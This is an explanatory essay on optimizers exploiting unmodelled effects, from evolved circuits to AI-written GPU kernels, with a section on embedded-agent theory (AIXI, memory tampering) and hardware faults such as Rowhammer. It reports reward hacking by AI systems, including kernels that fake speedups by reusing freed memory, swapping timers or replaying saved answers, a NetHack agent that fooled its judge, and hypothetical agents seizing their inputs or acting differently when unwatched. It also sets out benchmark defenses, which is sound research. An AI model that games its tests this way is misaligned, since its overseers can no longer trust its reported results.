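A simple model shows when unmodelled effects matter most. Suppose each score is the sum of M, the part that the designer's model predicts, and U, the part it leaves out. If M and U vary independently among candidates, following normal distributions with standard deviations σ_M and σ_U, then U's average share of a high scorer's advantage is

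σ_U² ÷ (σ_M² + σ_U²)

If σ_U is a tenth of σ_M, unmodelled effects account for about 1% of the advantage. If the two are equal, the share is half. If no candidate can do the task, σ_M is close to zero and unmodelled effects account for almost all of the advantage. The radio experiment started close to this case, because transistors connected at random almost never oscillate.

When a simulator computes the score, a search can exploit the simulator's mistakes but not physical effects it leaves out, such as stray capacitance. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes how Robert Feldt tried in 1997 to evolve software that brakes aircraft landing on a carrier. The search produced a braking force so large that it overflowed the computer's number format and came out as zero, which earned a perfect score for gentleness. Karl Sims's virtual swimmers exploited a simulator that approximated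 motion in small time steps. They twitched small body parts very fast, and the accumulated approximation errors pushed them forward.

However, candidates can sometimes affect the real computer that runs the simulator. In a 1997 tournament of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board, one evolved player won many games by opening with a move extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their boards to include it, ran out of memory and crashed. Candidates that are programs have many more ways to affect the computer.

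### AI systems that write code for GPUs

Most of the recent evidence comes from AI systems that write kernels, small programs that run on a GPU and are unrelated to operating system kernels. Faster kernels make AI cheaper to train and run. Developers score kernels on real chips because speed depends on details of caches and scheduling that are hard to predict. A typical test compares a kernel's output with that of a reference program written in PyTorch, a standard AI library, then times the kernel.

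In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search. The company said its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as plain PyTorch. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that a Twitter user had examined some of the kernels and found that they avoided the correctness check. Sakana apologized and explained that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" (quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). The company's revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), gives examples of cheating kernels with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. It also introduces a stricter test, on which some of the system's kernels still beat PyTorch.

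Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to a widely used set of kernel-writing tasks, describes a memory exploit of this kind. Suppose the test runs the reference program first, then frees the memory that holds the correct answer. The candidate requests memory for its own output, receives the same block and does no computation. The test then reads the correct answer from that block, so the candidate appears to have produced it in almost no time.

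Later work shows how common such exploits are. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 589 kernels, or 14.5% of all those that its AI agent submitted. The four most frequent exploits were:

- computing with less precise numbers than the task required, then converting the result back (259 kernels);
- replacing the function that measures time with one that reports a shorter time (134);
- moving work to a second stream, a queue of GPU tasks that the timer did not cover (100);
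- saving the right answers during the correctness check and replaying them during the timed runs (67).

Training a model on such scores can reinforce these habits. *Kevin* (2025), a model trained by reinforcement learning to write kernels, could earn rewards by copying the reference program, so its developers added strict rules against this. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) identifies six types of hack, including programs that run a kernel but ignore its results.

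FunSearch is a Google DeepMind system that writes programs to solve mathematical problems. According to one of its developers, quoted in *AI Finds A Way*, it found where the test stored the correct answer in memory and replaced it with one that was easier to reach. The next table shows where the leak was in each kind of case.

| Case | What raised the score | Where the leak was |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved radio | Signals from nearby computers | Physics |
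| Kernel that does nothing | The right answer, left in reused memory | Memory system |
| FunSearch | A change to the stored answer | Memory system |
| Less precise numbers | Faster arithmetic, with errors small enough to pass | Test program |
| Replaced timing function | A false time | Test program |
| Second stream | Work outside the timed queue | Test program |
| Saved answers | Results from an earlier run | Test program |

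The two memory cases arose from how software shares and reuses memory, not from memory cells losing their charge, as in Rowhammer. A case closer to the hardware comes from Wafer, a start-up that tests AI-written kernels. One kernel used more shared memory, a small, fast store inside the GPU, than the chip allowed. It therefore read whatever data lay beyond the limit, and the result could pass a test that tolerated small errors. A newer version of the GPU's software rejects requests that exceed the limit.

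None of these kernels is known to have used a stray physical effect. One reason is that they run on clocked chips that keep voltages within the digital ranges, while Thompson's circuit had no clock and could use any voltage. Another is that test programs are much easier to exploit than transistors. *CANN Bench* (2026), which scores kernels for Ascend AI chips, defends against the same kinds of exploit, such as hidden work and altered timers. An exploit that depended on one chip's stray capacitance would be harder to transfer to another manufacturer's hardware.

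### Catching exploits with physics and repetition

Physics can also expose a false score. Stanford Scaling Intelligence recommends calculating the shortest time in which a chip could possibly do the work:

time ≥ the larger of (operations ÷ peak operations per second) and (bytes moved ÷ peak bytes per second)

Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 × 4,096 numbers takes about 137 billion operations. Nvidia's H100 can do at most 990 trillion operations a second in the number format used, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.14 milliseconds. Moving the data takes at least 0.03 milliseconds. If PyTorch takes 0.2 milliseconds, no kernel that does the same operations can be more than about 1.4 times as fast, and a claimed speedup of 100 times must be false. This check misses false speedups below that limit, and it would wrongly reject a method that needed fewer operations.

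Wafer caught its faulty kernel by running it several times on the same input and requiring the outputs to match bit for bit. The leftover data changed between runs, so the output did too. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs each kernel inside a complete AI system and measures how fast the system produces text. Work hidden in a second stream either adds to the measured time or finishes too late and corrupts the text. The timer also runs as a separate process that the kernel cannot alter.

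No single measure has been enough to prevent hacks. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) added hidden tests and a fairer baseline, then had two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, read the kernels' code. This audit still turned up six confirmed hacks. Stanford Scaling Intelligence advises people to inspect any high-scoring kernel themselves, because new exploits keep appearing after developers fix the known ones.

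### Whether varied conditions remove the problem

Solutions that depend on accidental effects are usually brittle and take many trials to find. Thompson's circuit lost about 7% of its score when it was moved to another part of the same chip, and his 250,000 tests took over two weeks. Testing time limits the search less for kernels. Stanford Scaling Intelligence aims for tasks that take 1 to 15 milliseconds. At 10 milliseconds each, 250,000 runs would take 42 minutes of chip time, although writing that many kernels would take much longer.

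Thompson's remedy was to score each circuit on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages. To see why this should help, suppose an ordinary circuit scores 80 on every chip, while another scores 100 on the chip where it evolved and 60 on nine others. The second circuit wins if both are tested only on that first chip, but it loses if scores are averaged over all ten, because its average is 64.

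Thompson returned to the problem in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998). He and Layzell followed with *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000), so evolution seems to have produced at least one robust circuit. But evolving robust circuits did not become routine. Whitley and colleagues still scored their 2021 oscillator on a single chip, and it did not work properly on any other chip they tried.

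Varying the test conditions removes only the effects that differ between tests. If Bird and Layzell had used ten motherboards at ten temperatures in the same laboratory, all ten could have picked up signals from the same computers. To rule out the radio, they would have had to move or shield the equipment, which they had no reason to do until they knew about the signals.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes one case in which randomizing a test stopped organisms from exploiting it and another in which it did not. In the first, simulated animals had to learn which foods were poisonous, but food and poison always alternated, so they evolved to eat every second item. Putting the items in random order solved the problem. In the second, Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster, so he tested each mutant separately and removed the fast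 ones. The organisms evolved to recognize the test's fixed inputs and stop reproducing during it. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment, but the organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up reproduction. One that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could still reproduce quickly afterwards. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking reproduction rates in the normal environment.

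### When the optimizer understands the machine

An evolutionary search has to find an effect by chance and then improve its use of that effect in small steps. Thompson's early attempts failed because the score gave no credit for partial success. A language model can write a complete exploit at the first attempt, such as running work on a second stream, because its training data covers how GPUs queue work and how PyTorch measures time. FunSearch even guessed the names of functions in the libraries available to it.

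Stronger optimizers also find rarer exploits. *AI Finds A Way* describes an agent that had to reach a character called the Oracle deep in the dungeons of the game NetHack. A language model's judgements of progress guided the agent's training. The agent learned to eat a monster that causes hallucinations. Hallucinating made other monsters look like random characters, and the test counted a monster that looked like the Oracle as the real one. The agent passed the test 40% of the time with this trick, which earlier methods had never found.

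But reading helps only with documented effects. No manual lists the stray capacitances of a particular chip, and Thompson and Layzell could not fully explain their circuit even with the chip in front of them. A reasoning system would still have to experiment to use an undocumented effect, although it could choose better experiments than random mutation would produce.

Understanding how a kernel works can also help testers catch cheating. *SOL-ExecBench* combines checks on running kernels with a language model that reads their code. This works for a replaced timer, which is visible in the code, but it would not have explained the tone detector, whose logic diagram gave no sign that it could tell the tones apart. Even physical leaks that people already understand are harder to catch this way. A kernel could in principle use Rowhammer to change a stored answer or score, and its code might look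 like an inefficient series of memory reads. None of these benchmarks reports such a kernel, and there are much easier ways to cheat. Replacing a timing function takes a few lines of code, whereas Lin and colleagues needed four days to prepare their Rowhammer attack on a GPU with error correction.

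## Theories of agents whose own computation is physical, 2000 to 2026

The best-known mathematical model of an ideal agent leaves out the computer that the agent runs on. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Marcus Hutter defined this agent, now known as AIXI, and argued that it is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. Its major drawback, in his view, was that no computer can run it exactly. Critics later argued that AIXI would misunderstand its own hardware even if somebody could build it.

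### AIXI's formula

AIXI and its environment take turns. AIXI sends an action a, and the environment returns an observation o and a numerical reward r. AIXI does not know the environment, so it considers every computer program p that could be producing its inputs. It gives each program a weight of 2^(−ℓ(p)), where ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits, so a program that is ten bits shorter counts about 1,000 times as much. If m is the last turn it plans for, AIXI's action on turn k is

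a_k = argmax_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} (r_k + … + r_m) × Σ_p 2^(−ℓ(p))

The last sum includes only programs that, given the actions a_1 to a_m, would output exactly the observations and rewards from turns 1 to m. This excludes any program that would have produced a different past. AIXI adds up the future rewards in each possible continuation, weights them by the programs that predict it, and picks the action with the highest average, assuming that it also chooses the best action on every later turn.

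The formula assumes that AIXI's record of the past is accurate and that AIXI will compute every later choice correctly. It also can't describe the computer running AIXI, because every environment in the formula is a computer program and AIXI is uncomputable. Soares (2015) shows in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* that limiting the agent's resources doesn't solve this. An agent that considers every environment running for at most t steps per turn must itself run for more than t steps. The real environment contains the agent, so it also runs for more than t steps, and the agent gives its own existence a probability of zero.

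*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) explains that AIXI learns by eliminating programs that are inconsistent with its history, so a single flipped bit in its record eliminates the true program. A slightly longer program survives, which produces the true history with that one bit flipped. Specifying the bit's position in a million-bit record takes about 20 bits, so this program has roughly a millionth of the true program's weight. It makes the same predictions about the future as the true program, so AIXI should recover once it has seen enough new evidence. AIXI would attribute the flip to a one-time oddity in the world rather than to a memory failure. A flip that disrupts the choice of action is worse, because AIXI's formula assumes that such disruptions never happen.

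### The anvil problem

Rob Bensinger's *Solomonoff Cartesianism* describes an AIXI that people reward for scientific exploration and that drops an anvil on its own head to see what will happen. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called this the anvil problem. AIXI can try to predict which inputs will follow the impact, but it cannot represent the destruction of the computer it runs on. Bensinger calls such agents Cartesian, after René Descartes, who held that the mind is separate from the body.

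Bensinger objects to the obvious repair, which is to include programs that stop, because a stopping rule makes a program longer. If the rule adds 20 bits, the program that stops when the anvil lands starts with about a millionth of the weight of the same program without the rule. No earlier experience can change that ratio, because both programs make identical predictions until the anvil lands.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that the probabilities of the possible next inputs may add up to less than 1, because the interaction may stop. In AIXI's formula, a program that stops before turn m contributes no reward, so if rewards are positive, the formula favors avoiding actions that AIXI predicts will end its inputs. But AIXI has no good basis for predicting that the anvil will do this, because it has no hypothesis in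 which the anvil destroys the machine that computes its actions.

### Memory that the environment can rewrite

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau began to move the agent into its environment in 2011. Their paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* considers agents whose code the environment can read and write, so a flipped bit in the code can be modeled as something the environment does. The paper also gives the agent a "delusion box" that lets it change its own inputs. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the interviewer summarizes one result as showing that certain advanced agents would seize their own inputs to get the highest possible reward.

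A year later, Orseau and Ring's *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* examined memory separately. In their model, the environment supplies the agent's entire memory on every turn and may alter it. The agent can sometimes detect an alteration by working out what it would have done in each remembered situation. If the memory contains an action it would not have taken, the memory is false. This test misses an altered observation unless the alteration would have changed one of the agent's later actions.

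The environment can also keep making changes that pass the test. It lets the memory grow for a fixed number of turns, deletes half of the new part, changes the last remaining observation, and repeats. Every action left in the memory is one the agent would have taken, so the agent doesn't detect the changes.

A reliable clock would reveal the missing turns, but Orseau and Ring argue that an environment could still fool a reward-maximizing agent without limit. Once the agent behaves predictably, the environment can calculate which actions to include in a false history. They think an agent that seeks knowledge could be fooled only a finite number of times, because its actions remain unpredictable. They do not prove this, and they acknowledge a gap in their argument, since an environment might be able to turn a true history into a false one without predicting anything.

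Some environments provably defeat every deterministic agent. Suppose there are two possible actions, and the environment keeps resetting the agent's memory to the same state. It gives a reward only when the agent's action differs from the one the agent took on turn 2. A deterministic agent with the same memory always does the same thing, so it gets no reward. An agent that tosses a coin gets the reward about half the time.

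Orseau and Ring then designed an agent that knows its memory may be false. It asks how likely each environment e is to have produced its present memory, M:

weight of e ∝ w_e × Σ γ_t, summed over the turns t on which e produces M

Here w_e is the environment's initial weight, and γ_t gives more weight to earlier turns. The agent needs the sum because it doesn't know which turn it is on. To infer its own past actions, it would have to simulate itself in every earlier state it might have been in, so Orseau and Ring instead treat all past sequences of actions as equally likely.

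### One flipped observation in two frameworks

A simple betting game shows how this agent differs from AIXI. In each round, a lamp lights up green with probability 90% or red with probability 10%. The agent sees the colour, stores it as one bit, and later bets on it, earning a point if the bet is correct. Suppose both agents have learned these rules from long experience with perfect memory. Then the stored bit starts to flip with probability q before each bet, and in one round the memory reads "red".

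AIXI takes the record as what it saw. It has learned that betting on the colour it saw always wins, so it bets on red. The second agent, which follows Orseau and Ring's approach and in this example knows q, compares the two ways its memory could have come to read "red". Each round has only one moment at which it bets, so the γ terms cancel and leave

probability of red = 0.1(1 − q) ÷ [0.1(1 − q) + 0.9q]

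If q is 20%, this is 0.08 ÷ 0.26, or 31%, so the second agent bets on green even though its memory reads "red". The table shows each agent's beliefs when its memory reads "red" and how often it wins over all rounds, before AIXI has learned anything from its losses.

| q | AIXI's belief in red | Second agent's belief in red | AIXI wins | Second agent wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
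| 1% | 100% | 92% | 99% | 99% |
| 10% | 100% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 20% | 100% | 31% | 80% | 90% |
| 50% | 100% | 10% | 50% | 90% |

When q is above 10%, the second agent always bets on green, because its memory is wrong more often than a guess based on the lamp's usual colour. The agent's advantage depends on a good estimate of q. In Orseau and Ring's theory, such estimates come from the initial weights of the environments, and they concede that there may be no perfect way to assign probabilities to memories.

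### Agents that the world computes

In the lamp game, only the stored observation can flip, and the agent still computes its bet perfectly. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, removed this protection too. In their model, the agent is a set of bits in the environment, and the environment's own laws carry out its computation. Let s_t be the state of those bits at time t, ρ the probabilities that describe the environment, and u a measure of how good a history is. The value of a history is

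V(s_1 … s_{t−1}) = Σ_{s_t} ρ(s_t | s_1 … s_{t−1}) × [γ_t u(s_1 … s_t) + V(s_1 … s_t)]

Among starting programs s_1 up to some maximum length, the best agent is the one that leads to the highest value. The formula has no separate term for actions because an action is just another physical change. It also needs no special treatment for a flipped bit, which is one of the possible next states.

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. The agent begins as a square of cells and scores a point for each step that its "heart", a pattern inside the square, survives. Moving patterns called gliders can enter the square and destroy the heart, so the best starting program is the one that avoids them for longest.

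The same approach applies to the lamp game. Suppose the agent stores the rule "always bet on green" as one bit, which also flips with probability 20%. It then wins 74% of rounds. If it stores three copies and follows the majority, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time and the agent wins 82% of rounds, assuming the vote itself is reliable. A search for the best starting program would therefore favour the redundant version, even if the program contained no beliefs about bit flips.

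This is the most complete treatment of a flip in any of these theories, but it leaves the hardest part to the designer. Soares objects that the designer must supply ρ, which already describes what we believe about the world. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) add that the definition relies on a kind of superintelligent designer who chooses the agent from outside the universe. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. Agents that can rewrite themselves also face problems of self-reference. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) describes a model by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares in which naive reasoning lets such an agent put off an important task forever.

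### Naturalized induction

In *Naturalized Induction*, Bensinger aims for an algorithm that learns from data while treating itself, its data and its hypotheses as parts of the physical world. His proposal, which Demski and Garrabrant date to 2013, separates what the agent knows by introspection from what it believes about the universe, and connects the two with a "bridge hypothesis".

AIXI's only bridge rule is that it senses a symbol exactly when the environment's program prints that symbol, and it can never revise this rule. A naturalized agent could instead believe that its memory of a red lamp is the charge in a particular memory cell. It could then use ordinary physics to predict that a particle strike might make it remember the lamp as green. It could learn this by studying other computers, without first having such a fault itself.

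Nobody has turned this proposal into a full algorithm. The follow-up *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* calls bridge hypotheses "extremely awkward". Designers might penalize complexity too heavily in one kind of hypothesis and too lightly in the other. A bridge that works for one machine might also fail when the agent moves to new hardware.

Soares tried to state the problem precisely and found three open questions. The first is which environments to test an agent in, since most programs don't contain the agent and nobody has a good definition of what containing it means. The second is how to score the agent's predictions when the environment can change the agent's internals. The third is how to favour simple environments when they are possible physical worlds rather than programs.

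The older AIXI framework describes an agent only by its inputs and outputs, so it cannot express Soares's Heating Up game. In the game, a box gives the agent one prize if it asks for one, or ten if it breaks the box open with a very long calculation. But the box contains a thermometer and destroys all the prizes if the agent's computer gets too hot. Whether the agent should attempt the calculation therefore depends on how much heat its hardware gives off. This heat is a physical side effect of computing, like the cache changes that Spectre exploits.

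### World models with several levels

An agent that knows its memory is made of cells still cannot track every cell. One gigabyte of memory has over eight billion cells, and a computer cannot simulate them all in detail while doing its ordinary work. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent smaller than its world needs models at several levels of description and a way to switch between them.

In the lamp game, the higher-level model describes an observation as "I saw red", while the lower-level model describes it as a capacitor holding 0.48 volts. The agent should normally use the higher-level model and switch to the lower-level one when it has reason to suspect a fault. Demski and Garrabrant write that standard probability theory doesn't give a very good account of this. It does not specify when to spend effort on the detailed model, or what to do if the two models contradict each other.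 A contradiction may be harmless, because the higher-level model is only an approximation, or it may mean that one of the models is wrong.

An agent that knows the correct physical laws may still be unable to work out what they imply for its own circuits. Demski and Garrabrant call this logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory excludes it by assuming that a reasoner knows all the consequences of its beliefs. On faulty hardware this assumption fails in a second way, because the agent may also draw a false conclusion from true beliefs.

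### Later theories

Vanessa Kosoy explains in episode 14 of the podcast AXRP (2022) that infra-Bayesianism, her theory, is for agents that cannot assume the true environment is among their hypotheses. Such an agent can use a set of probabilities and choose the action with the best worst case. If it knew only that q in the lamp game was between 0 and 15%, it would be sure of winning only 85% of rounds by following its memory, but 90% by always betting on green, so it would ignore its memory. If q were really 2%, following its memory would have won 98% of rounds, 8 percentage points more than betting on green.

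Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy published with Alex Appel in 2021, also removes the fixed boundary around the agent. Its hypotheses describe both the physical world and the outputs of programs, and a mathematical rule determines which programs a given world is running. If a flipped bit changed the agent's decision, the theory would presumably no longer count the chip as running the agent's program.

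*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which is mainly about several agents learning together, points out that AIXI cannot correctly model even a world that contains a second AIXI. Agents in its framework predict their own actions as well as their inputs, so a bit flip that changed an agent's action could appear to the agent as an action it had thought unlikely.

Wyeth and Hutter analysed a similar but simpler repair, joint AIXI, which predicts its actions and inputs as a single sequence. They proved that in an environment that returns whatever bit the agent sends, joint AIXI never reliably learns even this rule for some sequences of actions. Those sequences are adversarial and uncomputable, so joint AIXI might never produce one itself. Rescaling its probabilities to add up to 1 fixes the problem, but the proof covers only deterministic environments. Wyeth and Hutter think it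 is unlikely to extend to random ones, such as an environment that sometimes flips the returned bit.

In 2015, MIRI researchers introduced reflective AIXI, a version of AIXI in which the agent and its possible environments all have access to an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that use the same oracle. When an answer would create a paradox, the oracle responds at random. The agent is then the same kind of thing as its environments, so its hypotheses can include machines like itself. But the agent still has unlimited computing power, so the theory does not describe an agent that makes mistakes because its hardware is faulty.

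### Whether AIXI could learn to protect itself

Defenders of AIXI argue that it could learn from experience to avoid damage. *The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) presents several versions of this argument in a dialogue with an imaginary defender. In one, the programmers lower the reward as AIXI starts to lift the anvil. In another, they make small, safe changes to its hardware until it understands what each part does. For example, they hold a magnet near a fuse so that its right arm slows down.

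Bensinger replies that this teaches AIXI to predict what its programmers will punish, which may not include every danger. AIXI might also notice that the punishments stop when nobody is near the button. And some accidents give no warning, so AIXI would not survive its first mistake to learn from it.

A commenter replied that children have the same problem, and that the commenter's own children would have been maimed or killed without parental precautions. This is a fair reply, because an agent that needs supervision at first may still learn later. Bensinger agreed that the criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI eventually arrived at a conception of death.

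Another commenter imagined AIXI running on machines in several places that share their data. If one machine were destroyed, AIXI could no longer see or act there, so it could learn to protect the others. AIXI could learn to value its sensors and motors this way, but it would have no experience of damage to its reasoning, because the surviving machines would still compute its choices perfectly.

Another defence is that AIXI could learn the effects of physical interference without understanding its hardware. If a magnet near the chip turns the command "left" into "right", the world and the magnet together behave like a program that receives "left" and moves the arm right. That program is computable, so it is among AIXI's hypotheses. AIXI could learn that physical interference changes the effects of its commands, and infer that an anvil might do so permanently. To notice a change to the command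 itself, it could compare its recorded actions with those it would have chosen, as in Orseau and Ring's test. A real machine would have to make this comparison on the same hardware that might be damaged.

The defender in *The Problem with AIXI* also argues that any naturalized agent people build will be a computable program, so AIXI can simulate it and use its predictions. Bensinger objects that AIXI would have to determine when to trust that program. Simpler programs may fit AIXI's past observations equally well but make different predictions about an event that has never happened, such as the destruction of AIXI's computer.

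Learning from experience works better for faults that recur and do little damage. In the lamp game with q at 20%, AIXI would find that it wins only 31% of its bets after remembering red. A program that predicts this pattern would soon outweigh the others, and AIXI would start betting on green, just as the second agent does. It would think that the game had changed, when its memory had become unreliable. If its stored rewards also flipped 20% of the time, the recorded win rate would be 38%, still low enough for it to learn the right bet. But an attacker who could choose which bits to flip, as in Rowhammer, could change the recorded losses into wins and keep AIXI betting on red.

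## Whether an advanced agent must model its own hardware

Theories of embedded agents are attempts to explain how an agent could represent the computer it runs on. They don't settle whether a practical agent would gain much by doing so. Most programmers never think about capacitors, and most of their programs work. People disagree about whether an advanced AI could also safely ignore its hardware.

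### The case for a physical model

The main argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing about AI systems that are smarter than people. *Rich domain*, an unfinished entry from the website Arbital, calls a domain rich if it has too many irregular possibilities for us to search and we can't easily prove that a given event won't happen in it. As a set of rules, tic-tac-toe isn't rich, because a program can list all 255,168 possible games. The entry describes tic-tac-toe in the real world as far richer, since a player could also alter the board while the opponent looks away. By analogy, a physical chip is a richer domain than its instruction set.

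Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, adds that we can't make sharp predictions about an agent if we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds. A novice can't foresee a chess program's moves but can be sure that it won't knock over the board. An agent that treats its computer as an abstract machine is just as sure that reading memory changes nothing, but Rowhammer makes that belief false. Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, an essay about defending the world against rogue AI, imagined a far more secure internet. In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky asked whether it would withstand "hardware vulnerabilities like Rowhammer that violate the logical chip invariants". He was asking about people defending themselves against an AI, but an agent that depends on a computer has the same problem.

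*Mechanised operational semantics of Rowhammer*, by Berger and Naseredini, contains a small program that shows how an agent could misjudge its own code. The program copies y into x, copies x into itself, and runs a procedure P only if x and y differ. By the rules of the programming language, P never runs, so an agent that relies on those rules would consider P harmless even if P deleted all the agent's files. But if x and y are in neighbouring rows of memory, using x can flip a bit in y before the comparison, and the computer then runs P.

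Such failures are rare in ordinary use but more likely when something is searching for them. *AI safety mindset* compares the strain of designing a smarter-than-human AI to the strain an intelligent adversary puts on cryptography. An agent's own search can have a similar effect without any attacker. Suppose an agent scores a million plans and carries out the highest-scoring one, and a hardware error makes one score in a million far too high. There is a 63% chance that at least one score is inflated, in which case the agent will carry out a plan with an inflated score.

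### The case for relying on engineering

The commenter anonymousaisafety, who cited a career in hardware and software, replied to Yudkowsky in the discussion of *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. According to the commenter, a Rowhammer attacker must know the exact hardware and software and which bits to flip, run code on the machine for minutes or days without interruption, and avoid crashing it. Designers can remove most of these conditions by keeping the program in read-only memory, refusing to run outside code, limiting network traffic, and having three separate computers vote. An attack that depends on luck would then have to flip the same bits on different computers at the same moment.

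Nethammer is an attack that flips bits in a computer by sending it large amounts of network traffic, without needing to run code on it. But the attacker can't choose which bits flip, so the commenter compares the effect to heavy radiation, which engineers already know how to design for. The agent that scored a million plans also has an easy remedy, which is to recalculate the winning score on another machine and move on to the next plan if the score drops.

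Ordinary processors were also good enough for a long time. Hochschild and colleagues, who reported Google's faulty cores, call it a "fiction" that a computer either works correctly or stops. But they say that for most of the history of modern chips, processors that had passed their tests protected people from the consequences of believing it.

This argument is strong for a satellite or a landing-gear computer. An advanced AI is more likely to run on general-purpose processors in a data centre, where it may execute newly written code. The commenter accepts that any machine running other people's code is vulnerable, but noted in 2022 that nobody had found a real attack using Rowhammer in the eight years since its discovery. That may be because attackers have easier methods, such as software bugs and stolen passwords. If AI systems remove most software bugs, hardware faults will become more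 attractive to attackers.

### The case for switching models when necessary

Demski and Garrabrant's argument for models at several levels suggests a compromise in which an agent treats its computer as an abstract machine until it detects signs of a fault. Possible signs include a rise in corrected memory errors, an unusually hot chip, or two copies of a number that don't match.

The lower-level model can describe how memory behaves without including capacitors or the movement of electrons through silicon. In an ordinary description of a programming language, reading a memory location returns one value and changes nothing. Berger and Naseredini replace this with a probability distribution over both the value read and the contents of memory afterwards. They treat writing the same way and leave the rest of the language unchanged. An agent could use such a model to work out which of its variables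 are at risk.

Silent data corruption gives no warning, so an agent could check for it by repeating a random 1% of its tasks on another machine. This adds about 1% to its computation, but on average 99 wrong answers will go unnoticed before it catches one. That is acceptable for labelling photographs, where one mistake matters little. For a decision that could cause a disaster, the agent should check the calculation before acting, even if nothing looks wrong.

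### When it pays to run a calculation twice

Suppose a calculation has N steps, each with a small probability p of a hidden error, and any error makes the answer wrong. The probability of a wrong answer is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Let C be the cost of one run and F the loss from acting on a wrong answer. An agent that runs the calculation once has an expected cost of C + P × F. It could instead keep running the calculation until two answers match. If errors are independent and two wrong answers never match, this takes 2 ÷ (1 − P) runs on average. It is cheaper than a single run when

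F > C × (1 + P) ÷ [P × (1 − P)]

With a trillion steps, an error probability of one in 100 trillion per step and a cost of $1,000 per run, the probability P of an error during a run is about 1%. Two matching answers cost about $2,020, so they are worth buying if a wrong answer would cost more than about $102,000.

As long as P is small, the length of the calculation hardly affects whether it is worth repeating. A calculation a tenth as long costs a tenth as much to repeat, but it is also a tenth as likely to go wrong. If each step costs c, the condition is roughly F > c ÷ p, which does not depend on N. With 100 trillion steps, however, 63% of runs would contain an error, so the agent should compare intermediate results every trillion steps and repeat only the stage that failed.

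The result depends heavily on errors being independent between runs. Some errors give the same wrong answer in every run, and duplication can't detect them. The table shows how large the loss must be before duplication is worth its cost in the $1,000 example.

| Share of errors that recur | Loss at which duplication pays |
|---|---|
| None | $102,000 |
| 50% | $202,000 |
| 90% | $1 million |
| 99% | $10 million |
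| All | Never |

Bit flips from passing particles belong near the top of the table, and a defective core that always makes the same mistake belongs at the bottom if the agent repeats the calculation on that core. Using another machine largely solves this, because Hochschild and colleagues found so few bad cores that a second machine chosen at random will almost certainly have good ones. The agent therefore needs to know which kinds of error recur and where, but not why the core is defective.

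### When somebody chooses the inputs

The error rate p is an average over the inputs that a machine normally receives, but an attacker can look for an input that fails. Facebook's faulty core, for instance, got 1.1^53 wrong every time. If only one calculation in a billion triggers a defect like this, the average error rate is one in a billion, but an attacker who knows the right input can cause an error every time.

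A second machine doesn't help if both have the same flaw in their design. Let q(x) be the probability that either machine fails on input x, and suppose that for any given input the two fail independently. The probability that both fail is then

average of q(x)², not (average of q(x))²

Suppose two machines share a flaw that makes them always fail on one input in 1,000 and never on the others. Because they fail on the same inputs, they fail together once in 1,000 times, rather than the once in a million expected if their failures were independent. If an attacker chooses the input, they both fail every time. A processor with a different design would be a better second machine, since it is less likely to have the same flaw.

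Rowhammer makes the error rate depend on the attacker's actions. Berger and Naseredini contrast it with the telephone-line noise in Claude Shannon's theory of communication, because Rowhammer's noise is "actively shaped by an attacker's chosen access patterns". The error rate also varies between devices. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes an attack that flipped 1,171 bits on one model of graphics card and 202 on another, so a rate measured on one card does not reliably predict the rate on another.

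Instead of relying on a rate, a designer can try to limit where errors can occur. Berger and Naseredini proved, with every step checked by the proof software Lean, that a program behaves exactly as it would on fault-free hardware under three conditions:

1. Using a row can flip bits only in rows closer than a certain distance, called the blast radius.
2. The rows that need protection are at least that far apart.
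3. The program uses only protected rows.

The theorem holds no matter how likely flips are within the blast radius, so an attacker gains nothing by making them more likely. This supports the case for engineering, because a program that meets the theorem's conditions can ignore Rowhammer. But somebody has to know two facts about the hardware: the blast radius and the physical position of each row.

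### Testing a machine with itself

When an agent tests its own processor for faults, each test depends on some other part of the same machine. A simple test adds 2 and 2 and compares the result with 4. If the circuit that compares numbers is defective and reports every pair as equal, even a broken adder will pass. The agent could test that circuit by checking that it reports 4 and 5 as different, but this test relies on the instruction that acts on the outcome.

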